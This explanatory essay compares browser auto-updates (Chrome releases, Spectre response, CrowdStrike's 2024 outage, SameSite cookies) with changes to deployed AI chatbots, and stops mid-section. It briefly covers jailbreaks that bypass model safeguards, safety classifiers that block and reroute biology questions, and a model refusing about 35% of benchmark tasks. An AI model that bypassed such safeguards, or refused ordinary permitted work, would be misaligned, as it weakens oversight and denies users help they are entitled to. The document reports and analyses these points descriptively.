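# Automatic software updates as a model for AI safety fixes, and where the comparison fails

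## What an automatic update is, and what can be updated in an AI system

An automatic update is a change to software that its maker installs without any action by the user. Web browsers are the best-known example. Software that stays up to date this way is called "evergreen". Web developers were using the word for browsers by 2013, when Dale's *Evergreen Browsers* defined an evergreen browser as one that "updates itself without prompting the user".

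Developers of AI chatbots can change their products just as quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on computers that the developer controls, so users don't have to download a new version or restart anything. Some of these changes are safety fixes. Whether developers should push them out the way a browser maker pushes a security patch depends a good deal on what an update to an AI system alters.

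### Why browser makers have a duty to update

The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, set out the reasoning for browsers in *The evergreen Web*, a finding it approved in February 2017. The group counts any product that can load arbitrary content as a browser, whether it runs on a laptop or a television. It says vendors must update browsers regularly, especially to fix security bugs and interoperability bugs (a page works in one browser and fails in another). Vendors should "ideally" do this through an automatic and secure mechanism, so the group recommends automation without quite requiring it.

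The group argues that an old browser hurts more people than its owner. Web developers want their pages to work for as many people as possible, so if enough people use browsers that lack a feature, developers have to build separate content for them or put off using the feature, which makes people with current browsers wait too. The damage grows with the number of outdated browsers in use. Some vendors leave features out on purpose, for instance to fit the limited hardware of a television. Others ship a fairly complete browser and then fail to update it. In trib.tv's *Browsers in things*, Andrew Betts, a member of the group, described bad browsers in a rental car, a hotel television and a gym treadmill, and suggested that a device could disable its browser after a year without an update.

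The finding does not apply to closed systems, such as digital signs or screens on a company's internal network. These systems never open the public web, so outside developers don't have to support them.

In July 2014, Alex Russell of Google had defended the view on the group's public mailing list that systems unable to update themselves should be upgraded or disconnected "for everyone's good". Larry Masinter (2014) of Adobe objected that devices with automatic updates cost more, so a web that assumes everyone has them would cut off some users. The 2017 finding calls for regular updates from vendors but does not mention disconnection.

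Updating everyone at once is tolerable only if the update doesn't break things that already work. In *The web is unversioned* (2025), W3C TAG asks that changes to the web be incremental and break as little as possible, ideally nothing. Browser makers can aim for this because public standards describe the browser behavior that pages can rely on. The closest equivalent for ChatGPT is the Model Spec, in which OpenAI outlines how its models should behave. It is much looser than a web standard, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions to it between September 2025 and August 2026.

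### Two meanings of "silent"

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes Chrome's updates as silent, meaning that since 2008 Chrome has downloaded new versions in the background and applied them at the next restart, which gives users a little control over the timing. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), by Duebendorfer and Frei, uses the word in the same sense. The word does not imply secrecy, and Google publicly discloses every security bug that reaches Chrome's stable version, the one most people run, including bugs its own staff found. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a notice from July of that year, gives a version number for each operating system and reports 370 security fixes. Google may restrict access to a bug's details until most users have the fix, but it discloses from the start that the fix exists.

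AI researchers use "silent" to mean almost the opposite. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in behaviour or system "without disclosure linking the change to a specific named version and effective date". An ordinary Chrome release is not silent by this definition, because Google publishes its version and date. A chatbot update is silent if the developer gives no version or date, even if it announces the change widely.

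An *automatic update* happens without user action, whether or not its maker publishes anything about it. An *undisclosed update* is a change to a deployed system with no public record of what changed, in which version and when. Updates to a chatbot are nearly always automatic, since the user has nothing to install, but disclosure practices vary.

### One message through a deployed AI system

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it consisted of several models and a component that chose among them. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took it for a single model. Most large chatbots now have many other components around the model, and a developer can change any of them.

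Suppose a person using the Claude app asks Claude Fable 5 what a raised white cell count on a blood test means. The app places a *system prompt*, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer in ordinary English, ahead of the question. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a prompt for a sister model, dated 24 July 2026. That prompt includes rules on weapons and child safety, as well as an instruction to avoid the word "genuinely". It also supplies facts newer than the model's training, for example that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July.

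The public sees only some of this text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports asking Fable 5.1 about a tool missing from the published prompt. The model described further blocks of instructions that the app adds for particular features. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits what Anthropic says.

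The next component is a *safety classifier*, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects some of them. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, so the blood-test question might well have triggered the classifier that month. When that happens, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus family answers instead, and the app is meant to show the switch. The prompt for Opus 5 includes a note that the user may have selected Fable 5 and may be confused. A block on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 can also lead to a switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

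A block by a classifier differs from a refusal by the model itself. Claude's application programming interface (API), which developers use to build the model into other products, labels both as a "refusal". A further field names the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

In ChatGPT, the same question would go to a *router*, the component that decides which model answers a given message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. The router bases this choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". The model can also depend on the user's subscription. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October 2026, it assigned GPT-6 Sol to the Plus plan and GPT-6 Luna to free users,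 according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

Settings then determine how much work the chosen model does. The most important setting is reasoning effort, or thinking time. Next, the system computes an answer from the prompt, the question and the *weights*, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Training changes these numbers. A classifier may check the answer before the person sees it.

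Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to an AI system into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, the system layer covers prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and settings, and the surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API. These differences can be substantial, because Anthropic's published system prompts do not apply to the API. Anthropic measures how even-handedly a model treats political requests using 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, and it reports separate results with and without the app's system prompt.

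### How fast each part changes, and what happens to the name

The developer kept the model's public name in every case below.

| Part | What a change takes | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, then tests | 3 October 2025: OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress |
| System prompt | Editing text | 18 January 2026: Anthropic revised the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
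| Safety classifier | New rules, new training data, retraining of a small model | 7 August 2026: Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 after several weeks' work |
| Router | A new rule, or continuous training | 3 October 2025: OpenAI began sending conversations that show acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model |
| Settings | Changing a value | 10 January 2026: OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking |

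A new prompt or setting needs no training, so the main delay is whatever testing the developer chooses to do. Willison noticed rules against reproducing song lyrics in the prompt for Fable 5.1 within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted this was a coincidence. *Post-training*, the later training that shapes how a model behaves towards users, takes more work. Even so, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026, thirteen days after introducing it, to reduce teaser-style phrases. The company did not say whether it used new weights or a new prompt.

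Automatic updates can deliver mistakes as quickly as fixes. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended, which it did not restore until 4 February. OpenAI's notes describe the January change in an entry dated 4 February. Changes to the GPT-5 router are harder to record because OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as users switching models, so its behaviour can change without a specific release to document.

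A model name can identify a *snapshot*, which is a fixed version meant not to change, or serve as an *alias*, which the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns that the company will regularly update the snapshot behind it. Anthropic gives new weights a new identifier, and its *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the company's undated names act as "evergreen pointers" to the latest version. Without changing the identifier, Anthropic can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the procedure that selects each word of the answer, and it acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

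The August change to Fable 5's classifier mattered to people with medical questions because it cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The person with the blood test might have selected the same model in June and August but received an answer from Opus the first time and from Fable the second.

Outside testers encountered this, as the AI education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis included the substitute model's answers in its results for Fable 5, so the score blended both models. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the notice of the switch appeared in a separate log instead of the response.

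### Five questions to ask of any update

A browser security fix suits automatic delivery because most of these questions have favourable answers. Each question has to be asked again for a change to an AI system.

1. Can the developer state the wanted change exactly? One bug in Chrome's July 2026 release was a "use after free": the program went on using memory that it had already given up. A correct fix stops it from doing so. OpenAI's prompt change of 22 January 2026 was meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational", and no one can say precisely when a model has become that.

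2. Can the developer test the change before release? Google can often reproduce a bug with a short demonstration attack and check that the attack fails on the new code. A chatbot accepts any question at all, so its developer can test only a sample of them, and often relies on another model to grade the answers.

3. Can outsiders tell which version is running? Chrome has a version number that matches a public list of fixes. Abraham and Bucknall found no AI provider, among nine, that lets an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one in its published safety tests.

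4. Can the developer reverse the change? OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its model o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring detected more flagged content. Such a *rollback* restores the earlier system. It does nothing about advice that people have already acted on.

5. Did the people affected know about the change and agree to it? The W3C group's case for keeping browsers current rests on the harm that an old one does to other people. A similar case exists for a filter that stops one user from getting help with a biological weapon. It is much weaker for a change in how a chatbot talks to someone who has come to rely on it.

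## How browser fixes reach billions of people

On 8 August 2026, a researcher named Lexi Groves reported a flaw in Chrome's code for WebGL, the feature that lets web pages draw three-dimensional graphics. It was a use after free, the same kind of memory error as the July bug. An attacker who controls what goes into the freed memory next can sometimes make the browser run their own code. Google rated the flaw critical, its highest grade, paid Groves $2,500, and released a fix on 8 September in Chrome 153. Google's release notice lists 230 security fixes in that version.

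### From report to restart

The notice doesn't record what happened to the bug during that month, but Google had described its usual process in July. Software now does most of the triage. It filters out spam and duplicates, then looks for a proof of concept, a short demonstration that triggers the bug. If the report includes one, the system runs it on the affected operating systems and browser versions and saves the technical details for whoever writes the fix. It also adds a severity rating and the date the bug entered the code, and assigns the report to a developer. People used to do this by hand, which took 5 to 30 minutes or more per report. By March 2026 Google had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025.

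AI drafts most of the fixes as well. One agent proposes several versions of a fix and another criticises them, in a loop that imitates an ordinary code review. Other agents write tests for all the systems Chrome supports. A human developer then reviews the result.

The approved fix goes into the public source code of Chromium, the open source project behind Chrome, but it isn't in anyone's browser yet. Google prepares each release on a branch, a copy of the code that it sets aside in advance, so a new fix would normally wait weeks for a later branch to become the stable version. Google instead merges serious security fixes directly into the current stable branch, then monitors that branch for new crashes and *regressions*, things that worked before an update and fail after it.

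These merges can come late. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) lists 17 August as the planned branch date for Chrome 153 and 25 August as the planned date for the final build. But the release notice includes a fix for a critical bug reported on 28 August, so Google must have merged that fix after the planned final build date.

Google says triage, fixing, testing and release together take one to two days, though that figure seems to be for urgent cases. One bug in the Chrome 153 notice took ten days from report to release, Groves's took a month, and a memory error in the code that decodes audio and video took six months.

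Once a new version of Chrome is ready, Google sends it to a small group of users first, a practice called a *staged rollout*. *Updating Browsers Quickly*, a post on the blog text/plain by a member of Microsoft's Edge team, puts this group at 1% to 5% of users. If they run into a serious problem, Google can pause the rollout and build a corrected version, which also replaces the faulty one on machines that already have it. If the cause is a feature still on trial, Google can switch it off remotely, because Chrome regularly checks Google's servers for new settings.

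Some parts of the browser, called components, update separately from the rest and may not need a restart. In the post's example, someone discovered that files ending in .SettingContent-ms, which browsers were downloading without special precautions, could compromise a user's device. In less than a day, a Chrome engineer marked the file type as dangerous in a list that Chrome keeps as a component, and users' browsers picked up the new list within hours. Chrome now also downloads an AI model, Gemini Nano, in the background.

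For an ordinary release, a small program on the user's computer checks Google's servers for a new version. When Duebendorfer and Frei described this program in 2009, it checked every five hours, even with Chrome closed. Google controlled the pace of a release by offering it to only a chosen share of the machines that checked. The update was installed in the background, but the old code, with the bug still in it, kept running until the person restarted Chrome, as it does today.

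### The patch gap

Chromium's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix as soon as developers add it. An attacker can compare the code before and after the change, work out what the bug was, and attack browsers that don't have the fix yet. Security engineers call this an n-day attack. Keeping the source code private would make these attacks harder but wouldn't prevent them, since attackers can also compare the compiled programs from before and after the fix.

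Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) defines the *patch gap* as the time between a fix entering the public code and its release in a stable update. The gap averaged 35 days until Google began releasing stable updates every two weeks, which cut it to about 15. In August 2023 Google moved to weekly updates and expected fixes to arrive 3.5 days sooner on average. A fix that becomes ready on a random day waits an average of 7 days when updates come every two weeks and 3.5 days when they come weekly. By the same reasoning, two updates a week would save another 1.75 days.

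Openness also helps with testing. People who run Canary and Beta, the early test versions of Chrome, receive fixes first and sometimes warn Google of a problem before a fix reaches the stable version.

Google can limit what attackers learn by restricting access to the bug report, though the changed code stays visible. It keeps the restriction longer if the bug is in a third-party library that other projects use and haven't fixed. This comes up often, since Chrome ships about 1,700 outside components to users in some form. The makers of other browsers built on Chromium decide when to release a fix to their own users, who can remain exposed after Chrome users are protected.

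Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises organisations to treat every update as equally important, rather than hurrying only when attackers are already using a bug. Google doesn't see every attack, and attacks become easier once a fix is public.

Google defines the patch gap as ending when a fix is released. For a user, the gap lasts until the fix is running, which can take weeks if they leave their browser open.

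### The 2009 study

In mid-2008, 45.2% of internet users were not running the latest version of their browser, according to earlier research by Duebendorfer, Frei and colleagues. Chrome came out of beta that December with automatic updates that users could not turn off. Duebendorfer and Frei could then compare Chrome's update method with the alternatives.

When a browser requests a page, it sends the site a line of text that normally includes the browser's name and version number. Duebendorfer and Frei read these lines in anonymised logs from Google's web servers around the world. They used a cookie to count each browser once a day, and followed each new version for 21 days. They measured each version's share of that day's users of the same major version, so people still on Firefox 2 did not lower the share of a Firefox 3 update. They could not include Internet Explorer, the most widely used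 browser at the time, because it reported only its major version.

The table gives the best result for each browser among its four most recent releases.

| Browser | What an update asked of the user | Share on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Nothing except an eventual restart | 97% |
| Firefox | One click, then a restart | 85% |
| Safari | Approval in Apple's system-wide updater | 53% |
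| Opera | A fresh installation, with about ten decisions | 24% |

Chrome fell short of 100% partly because some people had not restarted it in three weeks, and at the time it did not remind them to. Some internet cafés and test laboratories ran Chrome from read-only disk images, so the old version came back after every restart. Firewalls blocked some updates, and a few users may have deleted the update program. Some of the missing 3% may have been other software sending an old Chrome version number.

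Firefox led for the first five days, which Duebendorfer and Frei attribute to its frequent checks and a prompt that was hard to ignore. The hour of release may also have shifted the daily figures. Chrome may have started more slowly because Google offers a new version to only some machines at first, though they don't give this as a reason. Firefox's prompt worked quickly on people who were willing to update, and then the share of users who had updated levelled off. Duebendorfer and Frei suggested that Chrome add a gentle reminder to restart, and Chrome now has one.

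After their earlier study, people wrote to Duebendorfer and Frei to explain why they avoided updates. Some had seen a prompt appear in the middle of a public presentation. Others disliked a new interface or had found that an update broke their system. Duebendorfer and Frei conceded that nobody could guarantee that an update could be undone without side effects.

Duebendorfer worked for Google, so the study is partly a Google employee's assessment of a Google product, using Google's own logs. The browsers also differed in much more than their update methods, and people who had adopted Chrome within months of its launch were probably not typical users. The Safari figures are less open to these doubts. Safari 3.1.1 reached 53% of users in three weeks, but version 3.2.1 reached only 33%, after Apple began requiring a more recent version of its operating system. Because the browser and the updater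 had stayed much the same, this is fairly good evidence that an extra condition on an update keeps some people from getting it.

Duebendorfer and Frei also noted that people already accepted a loss of control over web applications, whose code changes without a version number visible to visitors. They saw this as a reason to update installed programs the same way. The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT and Claude, whose users can't delay an update by putting off a restart.

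### More fixes, sent more often

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* (2026) reports over 1,800 fixes for the year by late July. The increase comes mostly from AI tools that search Chrome's code. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that displays pages could have used the 13-year-old flaw to trick the rest of the browser into reading files on the user's computer.

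Many of these bugs had been in Chrome for years, so the large number of fixes doesn't mean that the browser has become worse. But attackers can study each fix, and they have AI as well. In July 2026, Google was testing two security releases a week and gave AI-powered attacks as its reason.

Major versions also come out more often now. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced that Chrome had moved from a four-week to a two-week cycle, starting with the version that contained the fix for Groves's bug. Each release includes fewer changes, so developers have less to search through when something breaks. Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are also adopting shorter cycles.

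A fix doesn't protect people who haven't restarted Chrome, so Google is working on "dynamic patching", which would remove the need for most restarts. Chrome runs as several processes, some of which display pages while others handle graphics. Dynamic patching would replace these background processes one at a time with updated versions while the browser stayed open. Google was still researching it in July. Chrome 150 added a simpler measure on Macs, where a program often keeps running after the user closes its last window. If an update is waiting at that point, Chrome restarts itself.

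Organisations have options that most individuals don't use. Those that need to vet software before it changes can put their staff on Extended Stable, a Google release channel that gets a new major version only every eight weeks. When an update might break existing websites, Google also gives administrators a temporary setting that keeps the old behaviour for several more versions. Administrators can also speed up updates with a restart reminder that escalates to a forced restart.

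Mason and Ravichandran call the two-week version the most secure choice and recommend it over the slower channel for most business users. Duebendorfer and Frei made a similar argument in 2009, when companies such as Microsoft released security patches on a fixed monthly date because business customers wanted to plan for them. The fixed date suited large organisations, which already had better protection than most people, but it left individuals waiting for fixes that were ready. Duebendorfer and Frei proposed releasing browser fixes as soon as possible and keeping the schedule for software that attackers were less likely to reach.

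### The joint response to Spectre

Some flaws affect every browser at once. On 3 January 2018, Project Zero, a Google security research team, published details of Spectre, an attack that exploits the way modern processors save time.

A processor often guesses the outcome of a check and carries on before the check has finished. Suppose a malicious page asks for item 500 in a list of 100. The browser's code checks for this, but before the check fails, the processor may already have read whatever is at that place in memory and used it to choose which of two other items to load. WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, explained that the loaded item stays in a small, fast memory called the cache even after the processor discards the result. The attacker times how long each of the two items takes to load. The faster one must have been in the cache, which reveals one bit of the data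 that the processor read.

The time difference is tiny, so the attack needs a precise clock. Google's *Meltdown/Spectre* describes two that web pages could use. The standard function `performance.now()` gave the time to within 5 microseconds. A page could also make a clock out of `SharedArrayBuffer`, a feature that lets parts of a page share memory. One part counted upwards as fast as it could while another read the count.

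All four major browser makers restricted both clocks within a week. In *Mitigating speculative execution side-channel attacks in Microsoft Edge and Internet Explorer*, Hazen (2018) announced on 3 January that Edge would drop `SharedArrayBuffer` and that `performance.now()` in both browsers would be accurate only to 20 microseconds, with up to 20 more of random variation. Mozilla disabled `SharedArrayBuffer` in Firefox on 4 January and reduced the precision of `performance.now()` to 20 microseconds. Google disabled `SharedArrayBuffer` in Chrome the next day and also changed Chrome's timer. Apple followed on 8 January with a timer accurate only to a millisecond, 50 times coarser than Firefox's.

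Some of this was deliberate cooperation. Mozilla's *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018) mentions work with other browser vendors, and Chromium's *Mitigating Side-Channel Attacks* describes Chrome's change as "in line with other browsers' response". People may also have been reading each other's announcements. On 5 January, Catanzaro sent WebKit's developers links to the other vendors' posts and pointed out what the changes had in common (*Meltdown and Spectre attacks*, 2018).

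Shared standards made it easier for the vendors to match each other. The two features had the same names and did the same job in each browser that supported them, so the other vendors could learn what to change from one company's announcement, and web developers could adapt to roughly the same change everywhere. Browser makers also contribute to a common test suite, web-platform-tests, which checks whether browsers follow the standards. These tests help a vendor see whether a security change has broken something that pages rely on, though they can't show that a browser is secure.

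The response to Spectre deliberately disabled `SharedArrayBuffer`, which had legitimate uses, and pages that needed it stopped working properly. Google later restored it in versions of Chrome with Site Isolation, which runs each website in its own process to keep its data away from other sites' code. Chromium developers wrote that all major browser makers were working on some form of isolation and collaborating in public on a way for sites to opt in.

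The vendors didn't agree on everything. In March 2021 a developer on the webkit-dev mailing list rejected a proposal to make WebKit's timer accurate to 100 microseconds, citing WebKit's own research but declining to give the details. Public standards permit this kind of disagreement, and web developers can at least see it and plan for it.

### What AI developers share

AI developers have a much narrower arrangement. In June 2026, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, listed six member companies in testimony: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reported that all the members at the time had signed an information-sharing agreement.

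The agreement covers vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. It also covers threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and signs that a model could help with large-scale harm such as a biological attack. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The agreement is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't cover an update that made a chatbot too flattering.

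Even before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had helped researchers at one member notify their counterparts at others about published work, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. This is fairly close to what browser makers do. The Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have since exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their systems safer. It gives no numbers or example of a resulting fix, so outsiders can't judge how well the sharing works. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

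Some of the secrecy is justified. Google can publish the details of a browser bug once most people have the fix. A jailbreak may never reach that stage, because a developer can't prove that a model resists every variation of it. The Forum also says some of its material is too hazardous to publish.

A shared jailbreak is also less useful to the recipient than a shared browser fix. Another browser built on Chromium can use Google's corrected code directly. An AI developer that receives a jailbreak from a competitor can test its own model against it. If the model fails, the developer still has to work out its own fix, perhaps by training a safety classifier, and then check what else the fix changed.

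In November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits policy makers, researchers and developers to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. It calls rapid alert systems essential and supports companies sharing timely information about serious incidents with each other and with governments. But on how to do this, it goes no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". It sets no deadline for alerts and doesn't specify who should receive them.

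The makers of all the major browsers took part in the response to Spectre, without a formal alert system. By comparison, only half of the Forum's six members had joined the Paris call for AI safety and security by its second day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on the first day and left the declaration open to others. The Dutch list a day later had nine governments and nine companies, and Sakana AI was no longer on it. Amazon was on neither list, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

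### The five questions for a memory-safety fix

A fix for a bug like Groves's does well on most of the five questions. Developers can specify the change exactly, and it is the same for every user, page and task.

Engineers can test a fix before release by running the demonstration attack against it, if the bug report included one, and they can keep a test for the bug so that it can't return unnoticed. It's harder to show that the fix has no side effects. For this, Google relies on its other tests, then on Canary and Beta users and the first few per cent of users to get the stable release.

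Outsiders can tell from the version number whether the fix is running. The notice for Chrome 153 lists Groves's bug as CVE-2026-87464, an identifier from a public catalogue of security flaws, so an organisation can check whether its computers still have the bug. Programmers can also read the changed code.

Google can reverse a faulty update, but reversing a security fix reopens a hole that attackers may now understand. Google would normally send out a corrected build instead. It can reverse other changes more freely, and in 2020 it temporarily withdrew a change to how Chrome handles cookies. Neither a reversal nor a corrected build helps someone if an attacker has already broken into their computer.

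Browser updates do less well on consent. Google publishes the fix without asking each user to approve it, and most people never read the notice. A user can delay the restart, and an organisation can choose a slower channel. Skipping approval seems acceptable for a use-after-free bug, since users lose nothing of value when it is fixed. Web developers had a better reason to object in 2018, because they lost a feature, `SharedArrayBuffer`.

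## Automatic updates that caused damage: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Chrome's cookie change in 2020

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an automatic update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of a September 2024 hearing, mentions grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems. It also cites an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

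One member of Congress asked whether an AI had decided to launch the update. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said no and explained that the update was part of a standard process that the company went through 10 to 12 times a day.

### Two ways to update one program

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor, the part of Falcon installed on the customer's machine.

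CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor, which contain new code, in stages. After automated and manual tests, each version went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to customers in general. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike calls the other kind of update Rapid Response Content. It consists of rules describing suspicious behaviour, which code already on the machine applies. CrowdStrike sent these rules to all customers at once, and the option to stay a version behind didn't cover them. It wanted to send them quickly because attackers keep changing their methods and a new rule protects nobody until it arrives. Google sends Chrome's list of dangerous file types to browsers separately from the main program for much the same reason.

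Meyers told the committee that CrowdStrike had not treated content updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information". The description was accurate, but data can crash a program that doesn't handle it properly. The same caution applies to editing a chatbot's system prompt, even though it is only text.

### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024. This version could look for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to each other.

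Each rule for named pipes had a fixed set of fields. Each field held either a particular value to match or a wildcard, which accepts anything. The rule definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. As long as the last field held a wildcard, the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

All of CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard in that field. The company ran 12 automated test cases during development, then a stress test on 5 March, using a rule designed to match any possible value. It released one rule to customers that day and three more in April. All four worked, but they also had a wildcard in the last field.

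On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in field 21. A program called the Content Validator had passed both rules because it checked them against the definition, which listed 21 fields. When the sensor next handled a named pipe, it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The sensor had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so it read whatever came next in memory, which wasn't a valid address, and Windows crashed.

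CrowdStrike says it trusted the new rules partly because earlier ones had worked. Those successes were weak evidence, since none of the earlier rules had used the field that failed. The staged release of version 7.11 hadn't exposed the fault either, because a staged rollout reveals only problems that the first users' machines trigger, and nothing could trigger this one in February.

Microsoft's certification had a similar limit. CrowdStrike submitted each new sensor version for testing with the content files current at the time, but it sent out new files every day afterwards.

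### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off during that time were not affected, but many that had already received the file kept crashing.

The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in startup to catch malware that does the same. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart as an ordinary application can. If it fails, Windows crashes too. After the crash, an affected computer restarted, loaded the same faulty file from its disk and crashed again, often before it could download the replacement.

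CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended restarting each machine on a wired connection, which would get it online faster than Wi-Fi and might let it download the corrected file before crashing again. If that didn't work, someone had to start the computer in Safe Mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft's *KB5042421* lists the commands. Computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key.

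CrowdStrike reversed its change in a little over an hour, but repairing customers' machines took up to ten days and in some cases longer. The company introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and a week later about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

### Staging the rules as well

CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages too. Each new rule goes first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a pause at each step to collect data. This would probably have contained the July fault, because the machines crashed so soon after receiving the file that even a short pause would have revealed it. Staging is less useful against harm that takes weeks to appear.

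Customers also gained some control: Meyers said they could receive new rules early, receive them at general release, wait longer or refuse them. He suggested early delivery for test machines and a longer wait for critical systems, but warned that those who wait go without the latest protection. CrowdStrike can't override their choice, even for an urgent threat. By the following summer, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could also lock a machine to one version of the content, and the sensor could detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into safe mode.

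Microsoft also changed its rules for other security companies. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members of Microsoft's antivirus partner programme must release security updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft announced a way to send repairs to computers that can't start, and began work on letting security products run outside the kernel. CrowdStrike maintains that kernel access remains critical. David Weston of Microsoft told SecurityWeek that whether security products run inside or outside the kernel was a much smaller part of the problem than safe deployment, which could prevent outages in either case.

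At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had already crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates incrementally, adding an automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel.

### A new default for cookies

Google took nearly all of these precautions when it changed how Chrome handled cookies in 2020, but it still had to withdraw the change temporarily.

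A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back with later requests, which lets the site recognize a logged-in user. Traditionally, browsers did this even when a page on a different site triggered the request. If a person who is logged in to their bank opens a malicious page, that page can make the browser send the bank a request with the bank's cookie attached, so the request seems to come from the customer. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery.

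Website developers had been able to prevent this since about 2016 with a cookie setting called SameSite. The Register's *Google warns devs as it tightens Chrome cookie security* (2019) explains that they could set it to "strict", "lax" or "none", or leave it out. Many left it out, so browsers kept sending their cookies with every request to their sites, including requests triggered by other sites.

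Chromium's *SameSite Cookie Changes in February 2020* (2020) says Chrome would start treating a cookie with no SameSite setting as "lax". The browser would still send the cookie when a visitor followed a link to the site, but generally not when another site embedded the site's content or submitted a form to it. A developer who needed the old behaviour had to mark the cookie "none" and also "secure", which restricts it to encrypted connections.

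Some sites had good reasons to use cookies across sites. Search Engine Land's *SameSite requirements for cookies* gives the example of someone who logs in to YouTube and later watches a YouTube video embedded in a blog. The embedded player can't read the login cookie unless the cookie has the new label. Systems that let people log in to one site through another were also at risk.

### Fifteen months from announcement to full release

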